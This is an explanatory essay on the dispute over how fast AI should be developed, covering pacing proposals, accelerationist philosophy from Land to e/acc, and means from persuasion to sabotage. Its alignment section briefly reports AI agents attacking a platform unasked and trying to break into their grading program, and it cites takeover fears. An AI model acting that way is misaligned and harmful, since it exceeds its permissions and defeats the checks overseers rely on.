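# Accelerationism, slowdown and sabotage: the dispute over how fast AI should be developed

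## What the dispute over the speed of AI is about

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people disagree about how fast those companies should go. Accelerationists believe that a technological or economic process already under way, including the development of AI, should be sped up rather than slowed down. Their opponents want a slowdown, meaning any deliberate reduction in how fast the most capable systems improve. Some want a complete halt, and a few think it is permissible to damage AI systems to get one.

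In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that his company and its rivals must all improve their models more slowly than they could. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it.

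### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2026 most of them are large language models, programs that take in text (and often images) and predict what should come next. Their behavior depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than written by hand.

Training begins with pretraining. Engineers gather enormous amounts of text and other data and run them through the model on thousands of specialised chips. At each point, the software compares the model's guess at the next fragment with the actual one and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. The model acquires its basic abilities in this stage, which is the longest and most expensive, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The largest training runs of 2025 probably took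 more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. That article summarises *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed.

Post-training comes next, and much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever earned high scores. A growing share of recent improvement comes from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers the same review. Reinforcement learning has driven large gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check whether a program runs or a proof holds. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, such as in choosing a new direction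 for research, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes.

People can speed up or slow down AI development through each of these inputs. A company that wants to move faster can buy more computing power. Anthropic signed deals worth $517 billion in eleven months, according to 母 (2026), *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天*, a Chinese news report. A government can restrict who makes or buys the chips, and a saboteur could wreck them. Owners of text and pictures can license their work or refuse to, and someone hostile can corrupt it before a company collects it (data poisoning). Staff can publish their methods, keep them secret, or resign. Managers can also reassign staff. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to safety and security work.

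### Alignment, superintelligence and existential risk

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Training by trial and reward makes this difficult because it strengthens whatever scores well, which may differ from what the engineers wanted. Amodei's main example is from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools without step-by-step instructions) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. No one had asked them to. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could within six to twelve months take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

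Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Many people who expect it soon think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Writers use this term in both a strict and a loose sense, which causes much confusion. The Indian Express uses the strict sense, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. Amodei uses the term more loosely to mean that AI does a growing share of the work of developing AI, and he thinks this has started across the industry.

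An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The botnet that Amodei fears would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. The existential worry is about a system whose aims conflict with human survival and which is so capable that people could not stop it.

Some researchers think that point is close. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months AI will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. This view is unusual even among researchers who fear such outcomes. Most of them think the danger is years rather than months away, and many people outside their circle dispute the premises behind these fears.

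### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. Its researchers give models a large set of tasks and rate each task's difficulty by how long it took people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a fixed probability, generally 50% or 80%. METR (2026) reported in January that the time horizon of the best models on the original set of tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

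METR's update for November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has since added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months.

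The other much-discussed figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's research and development. They estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The 1.9 estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

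Both figures rest mainly on tasks with clear answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the charts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in this use than the charts show, and that the gap between forecast and practice is widening. So "fast" has a fairly clear meaning for work that a computer can mark, but for open-ended work the little evidence there is points to slower progress.

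### Three separate questions

Much of the quarrel comes from treating three questions as one:

1. Is AI dangerous?
2. Would going slower make it safer?
3. What may people do to slow it?

Some people stop at the first question. According to 母's account, Trump told Huang by phone that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax, and the investor Michael Burry argued that language models are not really AI, so there is nothing to slow down. However, rejecting the idea of superintelligence does not settle the first question. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, an essay hostile to both camps, criticizes talk of godlike machines for distracting people from harms that AI already does, such as biased algorithms and the erosion of artists' rights.

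When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought AI carried serious risks, but the proposal made little sense to him because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. In his view, studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Because the models have changed, he now thinks that they are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

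Katja Grace (2022) collected the reasons she had heard from people who feared that AI could cause human extinction but still opposed slowing it down, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Some thought that restraint would hold back the most careful companies and hand the lead to reckless ones. Others thought that safety research goes best just before dangerous systems arrive, so an early delay would achieve little.

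Grace did not find these reasons good enough to dismiss the idea. Her tentative first guess on whether to try to slow some AI research was a strong "probably". She also complained that the phrase "slow down AI" makes people picture industrial sabotage or terrorism, when it could mean persuading researchers, agreeing on precautions between laboratories or regulating the trade in chips. A person who agrees with her on the first two questions can reject sabotage without contradiction. To think sabotage permissible, they would also have to believe, for instance, that it would slow development and that the harm to the owners and users of the machines is acceptable. Amodei, whose own company would be an obvious target for saboteurs, now also answers yes to both questions, and he wants legislation.

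### The positions, from maximum speed to prohibition

The people at one end of the dispute want AI developed as fast as possible. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, is the best-known example of this position. Citation Needed, in an unfriendly description, says the movement's adherents believe that pushing technology forward at all costs is the only ethical choice because the possible benefits far outweigh the risks.

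Selective speed means accelerating some kinds of AI and slowing others. One example is Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which favours technologies that protect people over those that endanger them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta takes a position close to this. He wants companies to use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing towards self-improving AI, though he expects each laboratory to set its own safe speed.

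Pacing means continuing to develop AI, but more slowly. It gives companies time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have. Amodei says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. One of his proposals would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to improve later ones. OpenAI's leaders have suggested a similar approach with tiers, in which a company would have to show that it can handle the risks at one level of capability before moving to the next.

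A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing systems above some level of capability, which is what the best-known open letter of 2023 requested. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay he announces that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, duly headlined this as a pause. Both descriptions are fair. One company has stopped one stage of one model's training while its smaller experiments continue. (At a doubling time of 3.6 months, six weeks is about two-fifths of a doubling, and rivals who keep training can still move the frontier.)

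A prohibition is a halt with no end date. Unlike a pause, which expires on its own, it lifts only if stated conditions are met. Grace's broad sense of slowing includes prohibition, since it covers halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety, which for some systems might mean for ever. A pacing rule could also become a prohibition. Amodei would like the law to block models above certain levels of capability unless their safety has improved to match, and if it never did, that rule would amount to a prohibition on all models above those levels.

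The scale measures how much restraint people want, but not their reasons for wanting it. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) defends pacing by arguing that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". He could vote for the same law as a researcher who fears extinction.

Accelerationists often call their opponents "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists). These labels don't distinguish someone who wants a few weeks of extra testing from someone who wants superintelligence never to be built.

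### The means, from persuasion to violence

How far a person would go to get a slowdown is a separate matter. The means form a second scale, and the objections mostly grow stronger as the means become more extreme.

| Means | What people do | Lawful for a private person? | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Argue with researchers, investors and voters | Yes | Yes |
| Law | Get legislators or regulators to set limits | Yes | Mostly |
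| Lawful obstruction | Use legal rights to hinder: refuse work, sue, oppose a building permit | Yes | Mostly |
| Civil disobedience | Break a law publicly, conscientiously and without violence, to change a law or policy | No | Yes, by definition |
| Covert degradation | Secretly make a system or its inputs worse, for example by data poisoning | Depends on the case | No |
| Property destruction | Wreck chips, cables or buildings | No | Either |
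| Violence | Injure, kill or threaten people | No | Either |

Sabotage means deliberately damaging or degrading a system, a product or its inputs to hinder the people who run it. It includes both covert degradation and property destruction.

The order is rough because the positions differ in several ways, including legality and openness, that do not change together. Civil disobedience breaks the law, but covert degradation sometimes does not. An artist who alters her own pictures to confuse any model trained on them, for example, may be within her rights. Covert degradation does lack openness, however. Someone who blockades a laboratory's gate lets everyone see who she is and judge her reasons, while the users of a secretly damaged model have no chance to object or protect themselves. States also fit the table badly, since they may lawfully use force that would be a crime for anyone else,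 and a treaty against dangerous AI might depend on such force.

People's views on how fast AI should be developed don't determine the methods they will use to pursue their goals. Someone who wants a permanent ban may do no more than write articles, while a saboteur may want only a few months' delay.

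## Accelerationism before the AI boom

The word "accelerationism" comes from a dispute among philosophers, mostly on the left, about how to get beyond capitalism. Some thought people should push capitalism's most disruptive tendencies further instead of resisting them. Benjamin Noys, a British critic of the idea, named it. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a reprint of a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Land, dates the coinage to 2008, while Cunningham, in *A Marxist heresy?*, places it in Noys's 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*.

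Neo-Nazis later took up the word for a different idea, their plan to hasten the collapse of society through terrorism.

### The passage in *Anti-Oedipus*

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari published *Anti-Oedipus* in 1972. In a short passage that later accelerationists often quote, they ask which path is revolutionary. They first consider withdrawing from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin had advised Third World countries to do, and compare this advice to fascist economics. They then ask whether to go further into the movement of the market instead, to "accelerate the process".

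The process they mean is deterritorialization, their term for the loosening of people, goods and ideas from fixed orders. A peasant who leaves the village for a factory wage escapes the landlord and the customs of the parish. Capitalism constantly loosens old orders in this way, but it also replaces them with new ones (reterritorialization), so the peasant now belongs to a social class and answers to a foreman. The cultural critic Mark Fisher, quoted in a primer on neonvagabond.xyz, concluded that the advice is to speed up the kinds of loosening that capitalism itself obstructs, rather than everything in capitalism.

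People have drawn a lot from this one passage, which consists mostly of questions and a "perhaps" and doesn't say who should do the accelerating or how. Obsolete Capitalism, in *The strong of the future*, argues that the passage makes full sense only when read with an unpublished fragment by Nietzsche, and reports that Christian Kerslake, a critic of Deleuze's work, found it "difficult to comprehend". The passage's vagueness helps explain how both admirers and enemies of capitalism could claim it.

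### Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and became the central figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group of graduate students, artists and philosophers. Blaze Media credits the philosopher Sadie Plant with founding it in 1995, though Spike Art Magazine names Land as the founder. Its members combined French theory with science fiction and dance music, and took a lot of amphetamines. They saw cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate or amplify themselves, as the key to understanding genetics and markets as well as computers.

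Land's best-known text from these years is "Meltdown", a 1994 talk. It describes a "technocapital singularity" that dissolves the social order as markets learn to manufacture intelligence, and includes the line "Nothing human makes it out of the near future." A year earlier, he had called capitalism an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of "enemy resources", by which he meant human beings.

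Land may mean the time travel literally, not as a figure of speech for a process whose end point explains its course. In 2025 he told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, that the CCRU's "Lemurs", entities that haunt the minds of the living, are not metaphors, and that "time-traveling AIs from the future" is roughly the idea. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on literal time travel and is better without it.

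Land had a breakdown in 1998, left academia and later settled in Shanghai. By 2012 he was writing for the online far right. His essay "The Dark Enlightenment" gave a name to a movement that wants to replace democracy with states run like businesses. According to the Kritik Bakış profile, he was just as scornful of human concerns after his politics changed.

### Land's argument, step by step

Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, is much plainer than his early work. He begins with two kinds of feedback. A thermostat works by negative feedback: when the room gets too warm it turns the heating down, so the temperature stays near a set point. In positive feedback, a change produces more change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land thinks capitalism is the second kind. Taken together with his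 texts from the 1990s, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Commerce and industry feed each other. Sales pay for machines, machines make goods cheaper, and cheaper goods bring more sales.
2. Laws, customs and governments dampen this loop, but it keeps outrunning them.
3. As the loop tightens, it depends less on anything outside itself and more of it runs automatically.
4. A loop that keeps finding better ways to grow is itself a form of intelligence, and AI is what it builds as it matures.
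5. The loop has no purpose beyond its own growth. Human wants keep it going for now, but they are its means and not its end.

In Land's account, capital accelerates, and he equates it with intelligence escaping human control. He sees people as its instruments, writing that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." On this view, the process benefits nobody, except perhaps itself.

The first step describes something real, and few economists would object to it. The fourth step is the weakest, because epidemics and bank runs also feed on themselves and no one thinks they are intelligent. Markets have a better claim to intelligence, since prices combine knowledge that no single person has and competition rewards solutions that nobody ordered. If "intelligence" means solving problems in this scattered way, markets plausibly have some. But an intelligence that uses people as means sounds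 like something with aims, and the 2017 essay doesn't argue for that stronger claim. Positive feedback also stops eventually, as when a fire runs out of fuel.

Land's point about time is stronger. He argues that acceleration keeps shortening the time available for deliberation, so institutions that set out to think about it find that they have started too late. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the tasks that AI can do would become about a hundred times longer in the two years that a law might take to pass. The trend may not hold, and a government can act faster in an emergency. The difficulty is still real, and people who want a slowdown worry about it as much as Land does, but they treat it as a reason to start early.

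### The left version: technology without capitalism

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted rapid change without capitalism. In their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, published by Critical Legal Thinking in 2013, they accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They argue that capitalist societies move fast but only in a direction capitalism has already set, and that true acceleration would include the freedom to choose the direction.

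Srnicek and Williams's main premise is that capitalism now holds technology back. They say companies fight patent wars and produce "marginally better consumer gadgetry" instead of anything that changes people's lives. They also argue that work has spread into every part of life, although the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a three-hour working day in 1930. They conclude that the left should take over the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and put them to common use, because destroying them or retreating into small local communities would be a waste.

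In "#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" (2013), Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek call for an organised left to accelerate technology's productive powers for the benefit of humanity at large, which would gain "collective self-mastery". The left would work through a range of institutions with their own money, think tanks and media. Williams and Srnicek argue that marches and assemblies are not enough, that secrecy and hierarchy have their place, and that a post-capitalist economy needs planning. Their model is Project Cybersyn, an attempt in Chile to run an economy with the help of computers. They admit that it failed, as did similar Soviet experiments, and blame the political and technical limits of the time.

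Land replies that their goal is impossible by definition. He says anything that can reliably drive social acceleration is capital, so a left-wing accelerationism could never gain momentum. This argument relies too heavily on his definition. If a planned economy one day outpaced every market, Land would have to call it capital too, and the word would no longer imply anything about private ownership or profit.

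*Critique of Accelerationism* contrasts the manifesto with the views of the Italian theorist Franco "Bifo" Berardi, who makes a more practical objection, that acceleration only adds to the power of capital. Events since 2013 have supported Berardi's view more than the manifesto's, because platforms and automation have advanced a great deal and private companies still own most of them. By 2017 Land was saying that left accelerationism had turned back into ordinary socialist politics.

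### The unconditional version: nobody at the wheel

A group of younger bloggers thought that Land's right-wing politics and Srnicek and Williams's left-wing politics made the same mistake of supposing that anyone could direct the process. They called their view unconditional accelerationism. Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) defends it with Marx's formula for capital, M – C – M′. Money (M) buys a commodity (C), which sells for a larger sum (M′) that starts the next round. In its account, this loop sets off others in technology, culture and politics, until society becomes too complex for any collective body to manage.

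The essay's best evidence comes from Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics who studied homeostats, machines that keep changing their settings until they reach a stable state. Four homeostats, all connected to one another and with 25 possible states each, settled within a couple of seconds. A hundred would need far longer than the age of the universe, because four machines have 25⁴ joint states, or 390,625, while a hundred have 25¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁴⁰. A planner can make the problem tractable only by reducing the number of possible states, which in a society means restricting the movement of people, goods and money and holding back new technology.

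However, the result depends on connecting every machine to every other. If the same hundred machines are divided into 25 separate groups of four, each group settles in seconds. Real economies lie somewhere between these cases, and much of what institutions do is keep one group's troubles from reaching the rest. The essay responds that rising complexity will also defeat decentralised planning, but it offers no calculation to support this. It says only that the restriction scenario seems unlikely, which is a forecast about politics and not a proof that restriction would fail.

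For the unconditional accelerationist, modernity as a whole is speeding up, and nobody is causing it to. Officially, this acceleration is for nobody's good, but the essay looks forward to the break-up of states and multinational monopolies, and recommends that individuals and small firms trade and organise outside them. Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020) likewise complains that readers mistake "anti-praxis", the rejection of collective political action, for doing nothing. One reader of the 2017 essay asked in the comments why anyone should care about acceleration that served no human interest. The hopes expressed in the essay suggest that its author took that question seriously.

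### Noys's criticism and the replies

Noys originally complained that accelerationists practise *la politique du pire*, the politics of making things worse so that something better will follow. Alex Williams, writing in e-flux in 2013, quotes him as calling them "an exotic variant" of it. Malcolm Harris, reviewing *#Accelerate*, a 2014 collection of accelerationist texts, similarly took accelerationism's premise to be that people should speed capitalism towards its doom. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale replied, in a post quoted in the primer on neonvagabond.xyz, that nobody in the collection holds this view. Land likes capitalism and doesn't expect it to collapse under its contradictions. Deleuze and Guattari wrote that nothing has ever died of contradictions. Srnicek and Williams want a planned transition because they don't think a crisis will produce one.

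Wolfendale is right about those authors. His reply works less well for Marx, whom they claim as a forerunner, because Marx took a position very close to what Noys described. In an 1848 speech that Land quotes with approval, Marx says he favours free trade because it drives the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme and so hastens revolution.

Noys (2025), in the second edition of his 2014 book *Malign velocities*, instead treats accelerationism as a symptom of the misery of work under capitalism. He traces it through episodes including Italian Futurism and the years after the Russian Revolution. He argues that people who cannot escape the machine console themselves by dreaming of merging with it. This may explain accelerationism's appeal, but it doesn't show that accelerationism is false.

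Noys (2025) argues in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, the preface to that edition, that accelerationists were right to criticise the left's fear of technology but replaced it with an equally uncritical love of technology. He says they turned technology into a mythical force and neglected the old question of who controls it. He thinks this is true of both left accelerationism and Land, because both inherited Nietzsche's taste for myth and will. He also admits that his own earlier work relied too much on Nietzsche.

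The best accelerationist answer to Noys is that no one is in a position to control technology. *Notes on Blacceleration* (Dean, 2017) quotes Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian, who edited *#Accelerate*, on the choice between defending an inherited image of the human while dreaming of escape, and accepting that the means of production are "going for a revolution on their own". If the means of production are doing this, Noys is asking for a kind of control that no longer exists.

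But this reply does not show that the process is good or that anyone should help it along, even if nobody can stop it. Triple Ampersand (2025) calls the step from inevitability to endorsement "the promotion of destiny into warrant". Land now recommends something close to resignation, telling Sobchak that "you can't command the process, but you can move with it". Effective accelerationists, who borrowed his picture of runaway capital and intelligence, campaign to remove limits on AI, which makes sense only if people's choices affect the pace of development. In that case, their opponents can also act to slow it down.

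## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began on Twitter in May 2022, when an anonymous account called Beff Jezos announced it. The account's owner later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

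In late 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google (Fortune, 2023). Verdon says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Guillaume Verdon* that journalists had compared his voice in recorded talks with the voice behind the account. His co-founder, Bayeslord, was still anonymous. By then several well-known technology figures had taken up the label, including the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up funder Y Combinator.

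Verdon exaggerated on purpose because, as he explained in a 2026 interview on physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, social media algorithms reward extremes. He took the position furthest from the fear of AI that dominated the Bay Area, whatever his own opinions were. Both founders have said they support work on alignment. Bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering" in a post quoted by The New Atlantis, but added that the "apocalyptoids" should still lose. So it is unfair to judge e/acc by its jokes, and the *Notes* are a better place to look for an argument.

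### The argument in the *Notes*

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is a long list of short points that its authors describe as "quickly put together". Arranged in order, the main ones run as follows:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter rearranges itself to capture more of that energy and turn it into heat (dissipative adaptation).
2. Life, intelligence, companies and markets are all cases of dissipative adaptation, on different scales.
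3. The universe therefore favours, exponentially, futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow smarter and use more energy.
5. A population adapts faster when its members differ more from one another.
6. Regulation and central planning reduce those differences, and so slow adaptation down.
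7. People should therefore let markets develop AI freely, even if the intelligence that results is not human.

The idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence comes from Nick Land, as the *Notes* acknowledge. The *Notes* add the thermodynamics, which they credit to the physicist Jeremy England.

### What the physics shows

Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. The amount of entropy that a process produces determines how hard the process is to reverse, as *Stochastic energetics and thermodynamics at small scales* (2019) explains. The Crooks relation, which the physicist Gavin Crooks derived in the late 1990s, makes this exact for matter in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature:

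P(process) / P(reverse process) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy produced and k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). A ball that rolls to a stop on a carpet might turn one joule of motion into warmth. The odds against the reverse, in which the carpet cools and sets the ball rolling, are about e^(2.4 × 10²⁰) to one, which is why nobody has seen it happen.

The relation compares a process with its own reverse. To reach their conclusion about favoured futures, Jezos and Bayeslord need to compare two different processes. Suppose some matter in state A can change into either B or C. Writing the relation for each change and dividing one by the other gives:

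P(A→B) / P(A→C) = [P(B→A) / P(C→A)] × e^((ΔS_B − ΔS_C)/k)

The exponential favours the change that produces more entropy, so the *Notes* have a point, but the bracket can outweigh it. If B produces 5k more entropy than C, the exponential favours B by about 148 to 1. If the way back from B is also a thousand times less likely than the way back from C, then C is nearly seven times as likely as B. Petrol in a can would produce a lot of entropy by burning, but it stays unburnt for years without a spark.

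In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012, published in a journal in 2013), England used the relation to derive a minimum for the heat that a replicator must release. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) gives the number of copies as n(t) = n(0)e^((g − δ)t), where g is the rate at which copies appear and δ is the rate at which they decay. Under England's bound, each act of copying must produce at least k ln(g/δ) of entropy. For a molecule that copies itself a thousand times faster than it decays, this minimum is about 6.9k.

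A minimum of this kind is like the least fuel a car needs to cross a mountain. The car that burns the most fuel doesn't necessarily go the furthest. If a replicator's durability and internal entropy stay fixed, releasing more heat raises its maximum possible growth rate, but it need not grow that fast.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, disputes even the usual reading of the bound. The paper argues that this reading would require decay to be copying run backwards, which cannot happen at a steady rate per copy. A dead bacterium, for example, breaks down into waste, not back into the sugar it ate. On this account, replication and decay are independent processes, and no universal law links their rates to the heat they release.

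England's 2015 paper on dissipative adaptation comes closer to what the *Notes* claim. It considers matter continually driven by an outside source, such as particles in an oscillating field. The particles change shape at random, but a change that happens while they are absorbing and shedding a lot of energy is hard to undo. These changes accumulate, and in time the matter can look as though it was designed to fit its energy source. This tendency depends on the obstacles between one shape and another. Driven matter can also change in ways that make it absorb less energy. For example, a wine glass that shatters when a singer hits its resonant note stops absorbing energy from that note.

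Dissipative adaptation may help explain how life started, which is the question that interested England. The case for extending it to companies and markets is much weaker, because the *Notes* offer no calculation that connects driven particles to states and corporations. Verdon seems to accept that the argument needs more work. He told Hsu that he had teamed up with people from the school of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who models brains as systems that minimise surprise, and that he hoped to formalise his ideas in peer-reviewed papers.

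### The wildfire and the library

Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that living things are far better at producing heat than a rock of the same mass. That's true, but a burning candle produces around a thousand times as much heat per kilogram as a person. A person gives off about 100 watts, while a candle gives off about 80 from perhaps 50 grams of wax.

The *Notes* say that converting free energy to entropy faster is "more optimal" thermodynamically. Suppose a wildfire reaches a library of a million books. At half a kilogram each, and 16 million joules per kilogram of paper, the books hold 8 trillion joules. If they burn within a day, they release heat at over 90 megawatts, far more than the library ever used for lighting and heating. If people ought to want what is thermodynamically optimal, they should let the library burn.

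Supporters of e/acc have a good reply. In the Hsu interview, Verdon measures a life form both by how much energy it uses to maintain itself and by how long it persists, and he says he wants to maximise the "coherence time" of civilisation. The library does far better than the fire on that measure, because the fire goes out when the books are gone, while the library helps people find new sources of energy for centuries.

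But this is a different measure from the one in the physics. The Crooks relation concerns the entropy produced by the process at hand and gives no credit for fuel that someone might find in three hundred years. The reply also values the library only as a means to energy, so the engineering shelves earn their place and the poetry may not. (One could say that poetry keeps the engineers going, but then the theory is following people's judgement about libraries instead of guiding it.)

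Verdon's work shows the same shift. His company, Extropic, designs chips that use random motion from heat to do the calculations AI needs. On Hsu's podcast he spoke of 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. He multiplies intelligence per watt by the watts that civilisation uses, and calls the product, total intelligence, "the ultimate good". If entropy were the goal, a chip that did the same calculations with a ten-thousandth of the heat would be worse than existing chips. Verdon could answer that more efficient chips would lead people to do so much more computing that total energy use would rise anyway. He may be right, but that prediction depends on how customers behave and doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

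### From "is favoured" to "ought to be helped"

Even if all the physics were correct and the universe did favour energy-hungry civilisations, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that statements about what is the case don't, on their own, imply anything about what ought to be. One commenter under the *Notes* illustrated this with a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor is right about the chemistry, but that gives her no reason to go untreated.

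The simplest way for e/acc to close the gap is to add the missing value judgement openly, as Verdon has done. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the adaptive process brought humanity this far, and that it "is good and we should keep it going". This makes the argument valid, but its moral conclusion depends entirely on the added premise, which is hard to accept without exceptions. The same process produced smallpox and parasitic wasps, and people can be glad to exist without approving of whatever it produces next.

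A more ambitious defence is that people already care about persistence without knowing it. In the Hsu interview, Verdon describes pleasure and pain as a "biased and noisy estimator" of how likely someone is to survive or pass something on. In his account, pain warns of danger, and heartbreak hurts because it lowers the chance of having children. He thinks it would be better to aim at persistence directly, since aiming at pleasure leads to slot machines and drugs.

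This may be roughly right about why pain evolved, but that is a separate question from what makes pain bad. If two patients will each live exactly ten more years, one comfortably and the other in agony, a doctor with one dose of painkiller should clearly give it to the one in agony, even though both will persist equally. Verdon's complaint about slot machines is a fair objection to valuing only pleasure, but it doesn't show that we should value persistence instead.

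Verdon uses the slogan "accelerate or die" to mean that things that stop changing lose out to things that keep changing, so anyone who wants to be part of the future has to speed up. This advice doesn't need to derive an "ought" from an "is", because it appeals to what people already want. But the biology is doubtful, since horseshoe crabs have looked much the same for over 200 million years. The slogan also assumes that accelerating won't itself kill people, which opponents of e/acc dispute.

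### Why help something inevitable?

Pam (2025), in *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, a repost of a Techdirt essay, accuses e/acc of subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative "framed as inevitable". Verdon told Hsu that progress follows from the laws of thermodynamics and that people can't stop it. If so, the movement seems to have no purpose. Yet in the same interview Verdon warned that his opponents could create a world government that stifles progress, and took credit for preventing heavy regulation, saying "we won, right? At least for now."

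These statements are compatible because Verdon thinks growth is inevitable overall and in the long run, but not for every group or at every date. He says some people can refuse, and others will leave them behind. Even if growth is inevitable in the long run, where and when it happens matters a great deal to the people it affects.

This version no longer gives a physical reason for speed. If growth is certain over millions of years, a delay of five years hardly affects it. In his best argument for hurrying, Verdon imagines two copies of the Earth, one of which accelerates and learns to deflect asteroids while the other stagnates and gets wiped out by one. That is a sensible reason to want technology, but it depends on survival not being inevitable. The question is then whether waiting is riskier than rushing, and thermodynamics doesn't help answer it for AI.

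Verdon also says that belief steers events through what he calls hyperstition, in which an idea makes itself come true. In his view, optimists build companies, while people obsessed with catastrophe explore dangerous designs and may create what they feared. His example is bioweapons research that ends in a laboratory leak. Such leaks do happen, and they are a reason for caution about some safety research. But fear also prevents disasters, as when programmers fixed software because they feared that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000.

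He asked Hsu to imagine a water bottle at the edge of the table, where it might spill over the cameras, and compared the urge to do something about it with his opponents' anxiety about AI. The comparison weakens his case, because moving the bottle is a sensible precaution that most people would take.

### Successors to humanity

The *Notes* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". In them, Jezos calls himself a post-humanist and argues that intelligence must move to other materials to reach the stars. Studio Dirt describes an early e/acc text as similarly calling on people to build systems that preserve human consciousness and whatever consciousness comes after it.

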